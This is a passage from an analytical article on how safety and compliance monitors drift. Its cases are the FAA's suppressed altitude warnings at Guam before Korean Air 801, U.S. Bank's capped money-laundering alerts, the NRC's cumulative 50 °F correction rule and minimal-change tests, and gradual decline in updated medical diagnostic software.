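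- **February 1996:** The FAA prepared a new version of the Guam software with the same ring, and it went live in April.
- **April 1997:** A second evaluation of the facility didn't mention the suppressed warnings at all.

The 1996 software monitored the same area as its predecessor, so only a comparison with the original 1990 coverage would have revealed how much was missing. As in rule 4 of the funnel experiment, the previous version served as the starting point for the new one, although here the copying added no further error.

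Guam is therefore weak evidence that small corrections accumulate, because one decision removed nearly all the protection at once, and the people who made it presumably knew how large the change was. Guam is much better evidence that a temporary setting can outlast the reason for it. The setting had no expiry date, and it had removed the nuisance alarms that would have reminded controllers of the problem.

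### What a working system would have done

Korean Air Flight 801 approached Guam at about 1:40 a.m. in darkness and rain. The equipment that guides aircraft down a steady slope to the runway was out of service for reconstruction, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above 2,000 feet until they passed a marker and above 1,440 feet until they passed a radio beacon on Nimitz Hill. The captain took the aircraft below both limits too early, and it hit the hill at about 660 feet, about three miles from the airport.

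For the NTSB's *Airplane Performance Study* (1998), investigators and FAA staff ran the Guam software without the exclusion, using a flight path that matched the radar data. In repeated runs, an alarm appeared on the simulated controller display as the aircraft passed 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before impact.

A separate radar display for long-distance traffic had its own version of the system, which was still active but silent. This version used a single minimum altitude for the whole approach instead of a slope, and it showed a warning only six seconds before impact. A flat threshold gives less warning because an aircraft several miles from the runway can be dangerously low at an altitude that would be safe closer in.

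The simulation tested the software, but preventing the crash would also have depended on how the controllers and crew responded. The approach controller had already told the crew to contact the airport tower, which had no working radar display. He would have had to notice the alarm and call the tower controller, who would then have had to radio the crew in time for them to climb. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough for all of this.

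That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the timing of the alarm. The approach controller was still supposed to be watching the flight but wasn't. When the alarm would have sounded, he was on a line to another control centre, and he stayed on it for about eight more seconds. The captain had also failed to react properly to an automatic altitude callout and to his first officer's call to abandon the landing. But an audible alarm is meant partly for controllers who are looking elsewhere, and a direct warning from the tower could have reached the crew much earlier than the first officer's call, which came about six seconds before impact.

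The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause of the crash. It found that the captain had prepared inadequately for the approach and flown it badly, and that the first officer and flight engineer had failed to monitor him effectively. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to those failures. As a separate contributing factor, the board cited the FAA for deliberately suppressing the warnings and managing the system inadequately. The FAA's later *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468* ranks the causes the same way but attributes the suppression to "reliability concerns" and omits the criticism of the agency's management.

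The NTSB exhibit shows that the change was intentional, although early press coverage suggested a malfunction. The Los Angeles Times' *Outside Expertise for the FAA* (1997) described the system as having "failed completely", and Flight International blamed a software error introduced during an attempt to reduce false alarms. Because the change was intentional, an audit that checked only whether the software followed its settings would have passed the Guam system.

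### The national recheck

After the crash, the FAA tested and recertified the system at about 190 sites across the country. The exact number differs by source. The FAA's press release of 15 August 1997 lists 192 systems in service, the NTSB exhibit from October gives 193, and Flight International gives 191. The first two figures probably differ because of Aspen, Colorado, where the FAA had taken the system out of service over false alarms caused by the mountains. Flight International may have left out Guam.

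According to the press release, all but two of the systems worked properly. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adapted the settings to a recently installed radar. The FAA flight-tested the system at 23 sites, and at Florence, South Carolina, it discovered an excluded area that it hadn't known about. Flying an aircraft low enough to trigger an alarm can reveal unrecorded exclusions that inspectors would miss by checking a list of known ones. The FAA flew these tests at only about one site in eight, so similar gaps may have remained elsewhere.

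In a closer look at ten control towers, the FAA surveyed 138 staff, and the air traffic personnel gave different answers about who was allowed to adjust the settings. No document explained how to choose the settings properly. At three facilities, technicians had entered altitudes as heights above the ground, although the software required heights above sea level. At an airport 600 feet above sea level, for example, a threshold of 500 feet above the ground should be entered as 1,100. Entering 500 would put the threshold 100 feet below the runway. The actual errors were hundreds of feet at two of the facilities and negligible at the third, which was close to sea level.

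In January 1998, three months after the FAA reported recertifying the warning system at every site, a Learjet crashed while approaching Houston. The NTSB found that the alarm threshold for that runway was 100 feet above the ground, but should have been 402 feet by the FAA's own method. Unless someone changed the setting after recertification, the FAA had missed the error.

The FAA made lasting changes by adding the system to its routine facility evaluations, requiring a flight check whenever it commissioned a new radar, and starting to build central oversight of software changes. The revision history of the FAA's *Standards and Guidelines to Define and Adapt Values for MSAW* (1998) dates the first version to 17 November 1997, three months after the crash.

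The FAA restored full coverage at Guam on 23 August 1997, 17 days after the accident, with settings adjusted to reduce false alarms. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have had about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash, and the old settings would presumably have produced more. The base-rate problem applies here too, but the FAA found a workable compromise soon after the crash, having left a stopgap in place for two and a half years.

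The tower at Guam went longer without a working audible alarm. In September 1999, an FAA representative said that the tower was receiving the warnings. Two weeks later, the FAA official responsible for the tower's contractor told the NTSB that the tower was not receiving them. The alarm was installed, but it would sound only if the approach controllers transferred electronic responsibility for an aircraft to the tower, and they never did. The FAA reconfigured the alarms on 24 October 1999, more than two years after the crash.

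## Alert limits in U.S. Bank's money-laundering monitor, 2004 to 2014

Staff at U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, limited its money-laundering monitor in several ways over about ten years, whereas the warning system at Guam lost most of its coverage in a single step. They did so largely because the bank had too few people to check the monitor's alerts. Staff capped the number of alerts it could raise each month, then lowered the cap while the bank was growing. They also measured what they were missing, so the case has better evidence than most.

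The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A suspicious activity report records a suspicion that may be wrong, so a miss in this case is activity that the bank should have reported but didn't. Nobody knows how much of that activity was criminal.

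Most of the evidence comes from settlements that US authorities announced on 15 February 2018, and some of the documents are stronger evidence than others. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Complaint* (2018) contains the Treasury's allegations in a civil lawsuit. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) contains the agency's own determinations. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Statement of Facts* is stronger evidence because the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted it as true in a deal to defer criminal charges. U.S. Bancorp's *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing for investors, includes a separate agreement in which the bank admitted many of the complaint's figures. Between them, the bank and its parent admitted the caps, the test results and the look-back totals.

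### How a cap hides a threshold

From 2004 to 2014 the bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. According to the complaint, Security Blanket added up the scores for each account or customer every month and raised alerts on the highest totals. An investigator reviewed each alert and decided whether the bank should file a report.

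The bank followed the vendor's advice and set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts a month. It could instead have chosen a risk score as the threshold and investigated everything at or above it. Alerts would then have increased with the number of customers, and managers would have had to hire investigators or openly decide to raise the threshold. Under a fixed cap, the effective threshold rises as traffic grows without anyone deciding to raise it, as the running example showed.

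Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, one in 1,000 of them harmful, and the same score curves as the running example. It caps alerts at 1,500 a month, doubles its number of accounts, and then cuts the cap to 500.

| Accounts | Monthly cap | Effective threshold | Harmful accounts caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 2.19 | 62 of 100 | 38% |
| 200,000 | 1,500 | 2.46 | 103 of 200 | 48% |
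| 200,000 | 500 | 2.86 | 72 of 200 | 64% |

To keep its original miss rate after doubling in size, the bank would have needed a cap of 3,000, six times the one it ended up with. Yet the figures its managers see have improved: the share of true alerts has risen from 4% to 14%, and the monitor catches 72 harmful accounts a month instead of 62. It also misses 128 instead of 38, but nobody sees those. A rising number of reports, such as the 47% increase that U.S. Bank projected between 2007 and 2009, therefore doesn't show that a monitor is catching a larger share of harmful accounts.

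### How the limits accumulated

U.S. Bank cut its cap on Security Blanket alerts from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. The "tuning committee" that made these decisions kept no minutes of its Security Blanket meetings, but according to project memos, the usual reason for a cut was to free investigators for the Queries. The Queries were rules, added from 2005 on, that searched for particular signs of suspicious activity and were more likely than Security Blanket to find it. Each cut was therefore defensible, as long as the bank followed up what the Queries found.

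The argument for cutting Security Blanket relied on the Queries, but the bank was limiting those too. It had 22 Queries and capped the six that usually produced the most alerts. The committee's minutes record no reason for those caps, and most of them stayed until 2014. For several Queries about wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate, and they had no written procedure for choosing until a regulator asked about it in April 2014. The wire report for June 2013 listed more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

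The bank also had a rule that once an account triggered an alert, the Queries would raise no new alert on it for 90 days, however high it scored. This applied even if the account's behaviour got worse or the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report. Accounts with a recent alert were presumably riskier than average. A consultant later studied three Queries and estimated that in 2013 the rule had stopped the bank from investigating as many as 6,000 "productive" alerts. FinCEN puts the figure at about 6,888. One account can trigger several alerts, so the number of suspicious activity reports the bank failed to file was probably smaller.

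From May 2009 to July 2014, SearchSpace didn't cover Western Union money transfers that the bank's branches handled for people without accounts there. In 2012 the bank processed 1.1 million Western Union transfers worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. Staff shortages also kept the bank from adding new alerts. In July 2010 employees proposed a database to flag customers named in subpoenas and other legal papers, which they expected to produce 340 alerts a month. The head of the anti-money-laundering department replied that this wasn't practical until he had the staff, and the bank shelved the idea.

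His successor, who arrived in July 2012, ordered an end to the cap on Security Blanket. In February 2013 the bank replaced the cap with fixed score thresholds, so further growth would no longer tighten the limit automatically. But staff had chosen the scores to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monitor went on raising between 380 and 610 a month. The new thresholds kept the earlier cuts in place and made an unofficial margin official. Comparing the monitor's output before and after the change would not have revealed a problem.

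The bank set most of these limits because it had too few investigators. It had 25 to 30 for much of the period and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. As early as 2005, an internal document described the alert limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk.

### What lay below the limits

From at least 2007, staff investigated a small sample of cases that fell just below the limits on several Queries, as if they had raised alerts. In December 2009 the department head reported to the chief compliance officer that staff had tested 47 cases, each less than 10% outside the threshold, and that 17 had led to a suspicious activity report. He gave this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.

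The later results were worse. In November 2011 the manager of SearchSpace told the department head that over the past year, 30% to 80% of sampled cases had led to a report, depending on the Query. FinCEN puts the average at 50%. By comparison, only one in 80 alerts *above* the threshold is true in the running example.

These rates can't be applied to everything the bank left uninvestigated, because staff tested only four Queries and only cases close to the limit. Cases with lower scores would presumably have led to fewer reports. But the sampling was well suited to the tuning committee's decision about whether the next few alerts would be worth investigating, and they clearly would have been. Committee members wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts.

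In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing. According to the Statement of Facts, the main reason was that the tests kept finding high rates of suspicious activity that the bank wasn't dealing with. The reason given in the official minutes was that most of the customers in question would eventually rise above the threshold and get a review anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The argument also ignored the delay in reviewing those who did.

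In 2014, senior managers learned of the caps and hired the consultant. It reviewed a sample of 68 accounts that the Queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits. It classed 26 of them (38%) as "productive or potentially productive", meaning that it could find no reasonable explanation for the activity. This is a looser test than whether the bank would have filed a report. For Security Blanket, it classed 21 of 97 accounts (21.7%) this way. The samples are small, but they suggest the tuning committee was right that the Queries deserved more of the investigators' time.

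The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed another 561 reports if it had kept the Security Blanket cap at 1,000 between April 2006 and December 2008 instead of reducing it to 500. The higher cap would have allowed at most 16,500 more alerts over those 33 months, so at least one in 29 of them would have led to a report. A manager short of investigators could reasonably have thought reviewing those alerts a poor use of their time, especially compared with the Queries. The estimate covers only that one cut, not the effect of having any cap at all or of the caps on the Queries, which had historically led to more reports than Security Blanket.

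### What the look-back counted

In October 2015 the bank agreed to an order from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Under that order it re-examined old transactions with the limits lifted and other faults corrected. This look-back produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports, on transactions worth about $719 million.

Only part of that total concerns the caps. FinCEN divides it as follows:

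| What the bank re-examined | Period | Late reports | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries (a separate analysis) | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash-vault services | Two periods between May 2014 and April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |

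FinCEN attributes the reports in the first two rows together to the suppression of alerts. These rows contain 1,528 reports and about $318 million, which is 72% of the reports but only 44% of the money. The last row has the fewest reports but more than half of the money. Much of that row concerns faults in the bank's customer risk ratings, which had left out facts such as a customer's occupation and country of citizenship.

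Even FinCEN's figure for the caps may be too high. The second analysis covers months after 2014, when the bank had already removed its caps, so it's unclear how the caps could have caused those misses. The 987 reports in the first row are a firmer figure, but the bank also widened what some Queries covered when it lifted the caps, and some of the reports may come from the wider coverage.

The look-back covered only a small part of the period in which the caps applied. The bank examined different six-month periods for different faults, although the press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, attributes all 2,121 reports to "just the six months" before the bank fixed its monitoring. Multiplying the total to cover ten years would be guesswork, since the caps and the bank's size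 both changed during that time.

The extra protection takes staff time and money. The look-back produced only about one report for every 11 additional alerts. By early 2018 the bank had spent more than $200 million on improving its anti-money-laundering program, and 228 of its employees had duties that included investigating alerts.

### Validation by the system's own manager

Regulators expect banks to have their monitoring software validated, meaning that someone independent checks whether it detects what it should. The OCC recommended this to U.S. Bank in 2008. When the OCC looked again in 2010, the bank had completed a validation, but the person mainly responsible for SearchSpace had done it. The OCC told the bank to get an independent validation.

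As late as 2013, the SearchSpace manager was still writing what he called a "biannual" validation and asking a colleague to sign it. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". According to the complaint, the colleague only read the document and confirmed that it made sense and that he believed it was accurate. The manager told him "you are sufficient" until regulators insisted on outside auditors. He expected them to do so eventually, at a cost of at least tens of thousands of dollars.

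The same manager ran the below-threshold testing and wrote the tuning committee's minutes. He therefore already knew the most important thing a validation could have uncovered, and he had reasons to keep quiet about it. When the bank ended the testing, he left the real reason out of the minutes, partly to protect himself and his supervisor. The colleague who signed checked only what the manager had written, so his signature added no protection.

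An outside validator could have picked cases from below the caps and had someone else investigate them. Without that step, the validator's independence might not have been enough. Security Blanket would have passed a test that checked only whether it raised alerts on the 500 highest-scoring accounts, just as the Guam software would have passed a check against its own settings.

### What staff knew and kept from the regulator

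The early years fit innocent drift fairly well, because the vendor recommended a fixed number of alerts and the committee had a sensible reason for moving investigators to the Queries. But the bank had recorded the staffing problem as a risk by 2005, and from at least 2007 it was measuring what its monitoring missed.

By December 2009 the chief compliance officer had the results in writing. In his memo, the department head projected that law enforcement inquiries would be 123% higher that year than in 2007, while staff numbers had grown by only 15.6%. He called an increase in the number of alerts worked "imminent and necessary". He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators. From the end of 2009 at the latest, the bank was choosing to accept misses it knew about. Better measurement would have changed little, because the people who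 had the results couldn't hire anyone, and the chief compliance officer didn't act on them.

Bank officials also hid the problem from the OCC, whose examiner had repeatedly warned some of them against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents that included the monthly targets for Security Blanket and results from the below-threshold tests. But officials didn't disclose that staffing had determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts.

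When new compliance officers arrived in 2012, the previous compliance chief discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps, telling them the OCC already knew about the practice. In 2013 they drafted a presentation for the bank's chief executive that warned about the caps, but the previous compliance chief removed the references to them. That year, the former department head told another manager that the program was an attempt to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

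The alert limits came to light in 2014 because the OCC assigned a new examiner, who had once worked at the bank. Around February the examiner found evidence that the bank was restricting its alerts and began asking questions. Some staff still held back the full answer for several months. In June the bank's new chief risk officer had it hire outside lawyers to investigate.

The settlements cost U.S. Bancorp $613 million in total. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies, then deferred the charges for two years in return for $528 million, which included a $75 million penalty from the OCC. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty but counted part of the payment to prosecutors towards it, so it added $70 million to the total. The Federal Reserve added $15 million. The total covers more than the alert caps, because the deal with prosecutors also covered the bank's failure to report Scott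 Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business and moved most of its money through his accounts at the bank.

U.S. Bancorp admitted to prosecutors that the bank had acted "willfully". In FinCEN's civil case, that word includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, so the agency didn't have to show that anyone knew they were breaking the law. The bank neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings. Its chief executive, Andy Cecere, said in a statement quoted by the Star Tribune that the company accepted responsibility for "past deficiencies" in the program. FinCEN separately fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations during his time there.

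## Nuclear power: a rule that adds up small corrections

American nuclear plants must keep a running total of their corrections to one important safety calculation. Each correction counts at its full size, whether it makes the result look better or worse. Once the total passes 50 °F, the operator has 30 days to report it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nobody kept a total like this at Guam or U.S. Bank. The rule is a safeguard against drift, but its existence doesn't show how often drift happened or whether the rule has reduced it.

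The NRC has a looser rule for changes to the plants themselves. Operators can make many of these changes without asking the NRC first, as long as each one adds no more than "minimal" risk.

### The temperature that operators calculate

Reactor fuel usually consists of uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. Water flows past the tubes and carries away the heat. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses water faster than its normal supply can replace it. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, so the cladding gets hotter until emergency pumps and tanks supply enough water to cool it. The peak cladding temperature is the highest temperature any part of the cladding reaches.

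Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle, so the tubes may break when cold water reaches them. Federal rules therefore limit the calculated peak cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). They also limit oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point and restrict how much hydrogen may form.

Operators can't test pipe breaks in a working reactor, so they use computer models. They simulate breaks of different sizes in different places, up to a complete break of the largest pipe, and look for the worst result. The models contain many assumptions and input values, and engineers keep finding errors in them or replacing them with better ones.

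Correcting the model is like correcting a monitor's score before comparing it with the threshold. If the calculated peak is 1,900 °F, the plant has 300 °F of headroom below the limit. A correction that lowers the calculated peak by 25 °F adds 25 °F of headroom without any change to the plant, and that extra headroom is real only if the correction is right.

### How the 50 °F test works

The requirement is in section 50.46(a)(3) of the federal rules on nuclear energy, which the government publishes online as the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. Operators must estimate the effect of every change to the model, and of every error they find in it or in how they applied it. A change or error is "significant" if it moves the calculated peak by more than 50 °F from the result of the last acceptable model. A series of smaller ones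 is also significant if

|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ| > 50 °F

where each Δ is the effect of one change or error, and the vertical bars mean that the operator ignores plus and minus signs.

Operators report smaller changes and errors at least once a year. They must report significant ones within 30 days and include a schedule for redoing the analysis or taking other action to show that the plant complies. If a correction puts the result above 2,200 °F or breaks another limit, the operator must also propose immediate steps to fix the problem.

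Suppose a plant's last full analysis gave a peak of 1,900 °F, and its engineers then make two corrections.

| Entry | Effect | Estimated peak | Net change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last full analysis (baseline) | | 1,900 °F | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the assumed pump flow | +30 °F | 1,930 °F | +30 °F | 30 °F |
| Better data on the fuel | −25 °F | 1,905 °F | +5 °F | 55 °F |

The estimate has moved by only 5 °F, but the total is 55 °F, so the operator has 30 days to report. At a second plant with the same baseline, engineers make corrections of +30 °F and +15 °F. Its estimated peak is 1,945 °F, which is 40 °F hotter than at the first plant, but its total is only 45 °F, so the operator can wait for the annual report. The total therefore measures how much engineers have had to correct the calculation since they last did it in full, not how close the plant is to the limit.

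Operators' reports typically contain a table much like this one, which serves as a change ledger. The total in the last column is always at least as large as the net change, so if the total is 50 °F or less, the listed corrections can't have moved the estimate by more than 50 °F in either direction. A similar limit of 0.25 on the threshold in the running example would have stopped the operators at the third of their five steps of 0.1.

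### Why the NRC wouldn't let errors cancel

The NRC adopted the test in 1988 as part of a revision that mostly loosened its requirements. Until then operators had to use deliberately pessimistic models, and research had shown that the cladding would stay much cooler in a real accident than those models predicted. The revision allowed realistic models instead, if operators estimated the uncertainty in the results and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Accounting for uncertainty in the final result avoids the problem in the gas-leak example.

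Some members of the public asked the NRC to narrow the reporting test. They proposed reporting only errors that had made a plant look safer than it was, or only those that pushed the result over 2,200 °F. The NRC refused, explaining in the Federal Register (1988) that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. If engineers discover that a model overestimated the temperature by 60 °F, the plant is safer than they thought, but the model still contained a serious mistake.

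Another commenter asked the NRC to let errors offset each other. The NRC replied that two large errors in opposite directions would then go unreported if their sizes differed by less than 50 °F. Corrections of +400 °F and −380 °F, for example, would count as a change of only 20 °F.

These are good reasons for ignoring the signs, but the NRC had less support for the 50 °F threshold. When commenters asked for 100 °F, it admitted that its choice was "largely judgmental". It considered 50 °F large enough to screen out trivial corrections, and it pointed out that crossing the threshold only triggered a report, with no further action until the NRC had judged how serious the matter was. That understates the burden a little, since the operator has to send a schedule for reanalysis or other action with the report.

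The NRC also kept the annual reports of small corrections because even a small correction departs from the model it had reviewed and accepted. Some commenters considered these reports pointless. Despite keeping the reports, the NRC expected operators to file fewer of them and redo fewer analyses than under its previous interpretation of the rules.

### What the total can miss

When an operator redoes the full analysis with an acceptable model, the new result becomes the baseline and the total of corrections restarts from zero. This is reasonable because a full calculation replaces separate estimates and shows how the corrections affect one another, but the total no longer includes earlier changes. Suppose engineers add 45 °F of corrections and then redo the analysis, and they do this five times. The calculated peak rises from 1,900 to 2,125 °F, yet the total never reaches 50 °F. To see the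 full 225 °F increase, the operator would have to compare the latest result with the first baseline.

The plant would still have to stay below 2,200 °F, which limits how far this can go. Nobody at U.S. Bank had set an equivalent limit on the share of suspicious activity the bank could miss.

The total includes only errors that someone has discovered. In a 2009 information notice, the NRC warned operators that fuel models approved before 1999 might overstate how well heavily used fuel conducts heat. A model can contain an error like that for years while its recorded total stays low. Operators also supply the estimate of each effect, so an operator that consistently underestimates the effects will report too low a total.

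The limits themselves can also be wrong, and a ledger of corrections to the calculated temperature can't show whether they are. Research on heavily used fuel identified new ways in which cladding becomes brittle, and the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed replacing the 17% oxidation limit with limits based on tests of each alloy. The agency's commissioners sent the draft final rule back to the staff in April 2024, according to the NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025). In that document the NRC also rejected a petition from Ralph Meyer, who wanted to replace both the temperature and the oxidation limits with limits on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1% after a small pipe break and 10% after a large one. He argued that engineers misunderstood the technical basis of the existing limits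 and that calculations for the part of a tube that bursts were very uncertain. The NRC preferred an approach based on risk.

### Whether the rule still applies

The 50 °F test was still in the federal rules on 17 July 2026, and section 50.46 had not changed since 2007. But the NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a package of 17 measures, which POWER describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

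The summary of main provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* doesn't mention the 50 °F test. It lists new rules for reactor fuel and a provision that would let operators propose their own risk-based or performance-based acceptance criteria as alternatives to existing requirements. An operator might be able to use that provision to replace some of the cooling criteria, even if the NRC left section 50.46 unchanged.

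None of this is final yet. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 29 December as the planned publication date, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commissioners would review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) lists another planned proposal covering the same part of the rulebook. The test appears to be in force as of early October 2026, but it could change within months.

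### Calibration records for physical instruments

A pressure gauge or temperature sensor can drift as its parts age. The NRC's 2021 setpoint guide, described earlier, covers the allowance that engineers leave for such errors. The allowance protects the plant only if the instruments drift no more than the engineers assumed, which technicians check whenever they calibrate an instrument.

Technicians first feed the instrument a known signal and record the value at which it acts, called the as-found value. They adjust the instrument if necessary, then record the value at which it now acts, called the as-left value. Each value has a permitted band. The as-left band is narrow and reflects how precisely a technician can set the instrument. The as-found band is wider because it also allows for the drift that engineers expect between calibrations.

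Suppose an instrument is meant to shut down a reactor when the pressure reaches 100 units. Technicians may leave the setting anywhere from 99.5 to 100.5, and they expect to find it between 98.5 and 101.5 at the next check.

| Calibration | Left last time | Found | Drift | Left this time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.9 | +0.9 | 100.1 |
| 2 | 100.1 | 101.1 | +1.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 101.2 | +1.2 | 99.9 |
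| 4 | 99.9 | 100.8 | +0.9 | 100.0 |

The instrument passes every time, but it has drifted upward in all four periods, so it ends each one acting later than it should. If upward and downward drift were equally likely, four in a row in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the drift is systematic. Eight in a row would happen one time in 128. The pattern matters if the plant wants to calibrate less often, because drift that averages 1.0 per period could reach 2.0 if the period doubled, which would put the instrument outside its band.

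None of this would be visible if technicians recorded only the as-left values, which are all within 0.1 of the target. Each adjustment removes the drift from the instrument, so only the records show it. Comparing the as-found value only with the setting can also understate the drift. An instrument left at 99.6 and found at 101.4 is within its as-found band, but it has moved by 1.8, more than the 1.5 that the band allows on either side of the setting.

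In *Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-17*, NRC staff took the position that when technicians find an instrument too far from its expected value, the operator has to evaluate whether it's working properly, even if it would still have acted in time. Resetting the instrument isn't enough, because a large deviation may be the first sign that it is failing.

The as-left band also prevents the mistake in rule 2 of the funnel experiment. If technicians find the instrument at 100.3, they can leave it alone, since the deviation may be random error in the test.

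### Minimal increases in risk

Since 1962, Section 50.59 of the same rules has allowed operators to make some changes to their plants without prior approval. Operators compare each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains why it is safe. Under the version in force in the 1990s, an operator needed approval if a change might increase the probability or the consequences of an accident covered in the report, or reduce the margin of safety behind the plant's operating limits. Read literally, the rule required a review for even a tiny increase in risk, but operators and inspectors disagreed about how literally to read it.

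The NRC's 1998 proposal to revise the rule, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments*, warned that too strict a test would make engineers and regulators waste time reviewing changes that didn't matter. It also warned that safety margins could erode without any review if the test was too loose, "particularly from the cumulative effect of more than one change". The final rule of 1999 requires approval for "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or of an equipment malfunction.

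To address the worry about accumulation, the NRC kept each step small and set some fixed boundaries. An operator can't use section 50.59 to exceed or alter the design limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material, including the cladding. The operator must also keep the safety analysis report up to date, so that the effects of past changes are recorded. But section 50.59 has no running total like the one in section 50.46. The operator compares each new change with the updated report, so the baseline moves with every change, much as the target does in rule 4 of the funnel experiment.

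Industry guidance on the rule, endorsed by the NRC in 2000, counts an increase in the calculated radiation dose after an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose the limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the calculated dose is 5 rem. The first change can add 2 rem, 10% of the 20-rem gap. The second can add 1.8 rem, because the gap is now 18. After five changes of the maximum size the dose is 13.2 rem, and after ten it is 18.0 rem.

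| Changes of maximum size | Calculated dose | Gap left below 25 rem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 rem | 20.0 rem |
| 1 | 7.0 rem | 18.0 rem |
| 5 | 13.2 rem | 11.8 rem |
| 10 | 18.0 rem | 7.0 rem |

The steps shrink as the dose approaches the limit, so the dose never reaches it. Still, five changes can more than double the dose without prior approval, whereas a 10% cap on the total increase would have allowed only 2 rem. This is a worst case, because few changes would use the whole allowance, some would reduce the dose, and the guidance applies lower ceilings to some accidents.

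The 2026 proposal would loosen section 50.59 in two ways. First, operators could use a computer model of the plant's overall risk to show that an increase is minimal. They would calculate how much a change adds to the yearly probability of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. They would also have to maintain the plant's safety margins and its layers of backup protection.

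Numbers like these could make accumulation easier to control, because people can add up probabilities but not a series of written judgments that each change was minimal. A risk model that includes all the earlier changes would show their combined effect. However, the NRC's explanation of this proposal doesn't set a limit on the total. The size of the problem depends on how large an increase counts as minimal. Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's general guide to such decisions, classifies an increase in the probability of core damage as very small if it is less than one in a million per year. Ten increases of nearly that size add up to almost one in 100,000 per year, which is the largest increase the NRC would normally consider in a request for a single change. The guide calls for operators to consider the cumulative effect of earlier changes, but whether they would have to do so for changes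 they make without approval depends on the final rule and its guidance.

The second proposal concerns the methods operators use to analyse safety. At present, they need approval to depart from a method described in the safety analysis report, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same" or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Under the proposal, an operator could change methods without asking if the NRC had approved its program for testing models and measuring their uncertainty. The NRC argues that the current rule discourages operators from adopting better software because they need a license amendment to use it. The concern is reasonable, because an outdated model can also be badly miscalibrated.

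But changing the method and the plant together can hide an increase in risk. Suppose a change to the plant raises the expected dose by 2 rem, while a new method lowers the calculated dose by 3 rem. The calculated dose falls by 1 rem overall, although the plant has become less safe. To prevent this, NRC staff insisted in 1997 that operators use the same method to analyse the plant before and after a change. That comparison would become more important if operators could update their methods more freely.

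## Medical software: when every update passes and the product gets worse

A company that sells diagnostic software can retrain it every month, and each new version can pass a reasonable test while the product slowly gets worse. Statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where quality can slip if each new drug only has to be about as good as the one before. The main evidence for software comes from simulations, which show how the decline can happen but not how often it has happened to products on the market.

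The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells medical device companies to compare each changed device with the last version the agency cleared. Nuclear operators similarly count corrections from their last full analysis, but the FDA sets no numerical threshold like the 50 °F used for nuclear plants.

### How a worse version passes

The program ContaCT checks brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist if it finds any. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that in its evaluation, ContaCT caught 87% of the blockages and raised a false alarm on 11% of the other scans.

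Suppose the maker of a similar product wants to change it so that it runs faster or needs fewer measurements. A regulator could use a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the new version isn't less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin. Testers estimate the difference in accuracy and a range of uncertainty around it, and the new version passes if even the pessimistic end of that range is within the margin. Requiring proof that the new version is more accurate would block useful changes that leave accuracy the same, and no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal.

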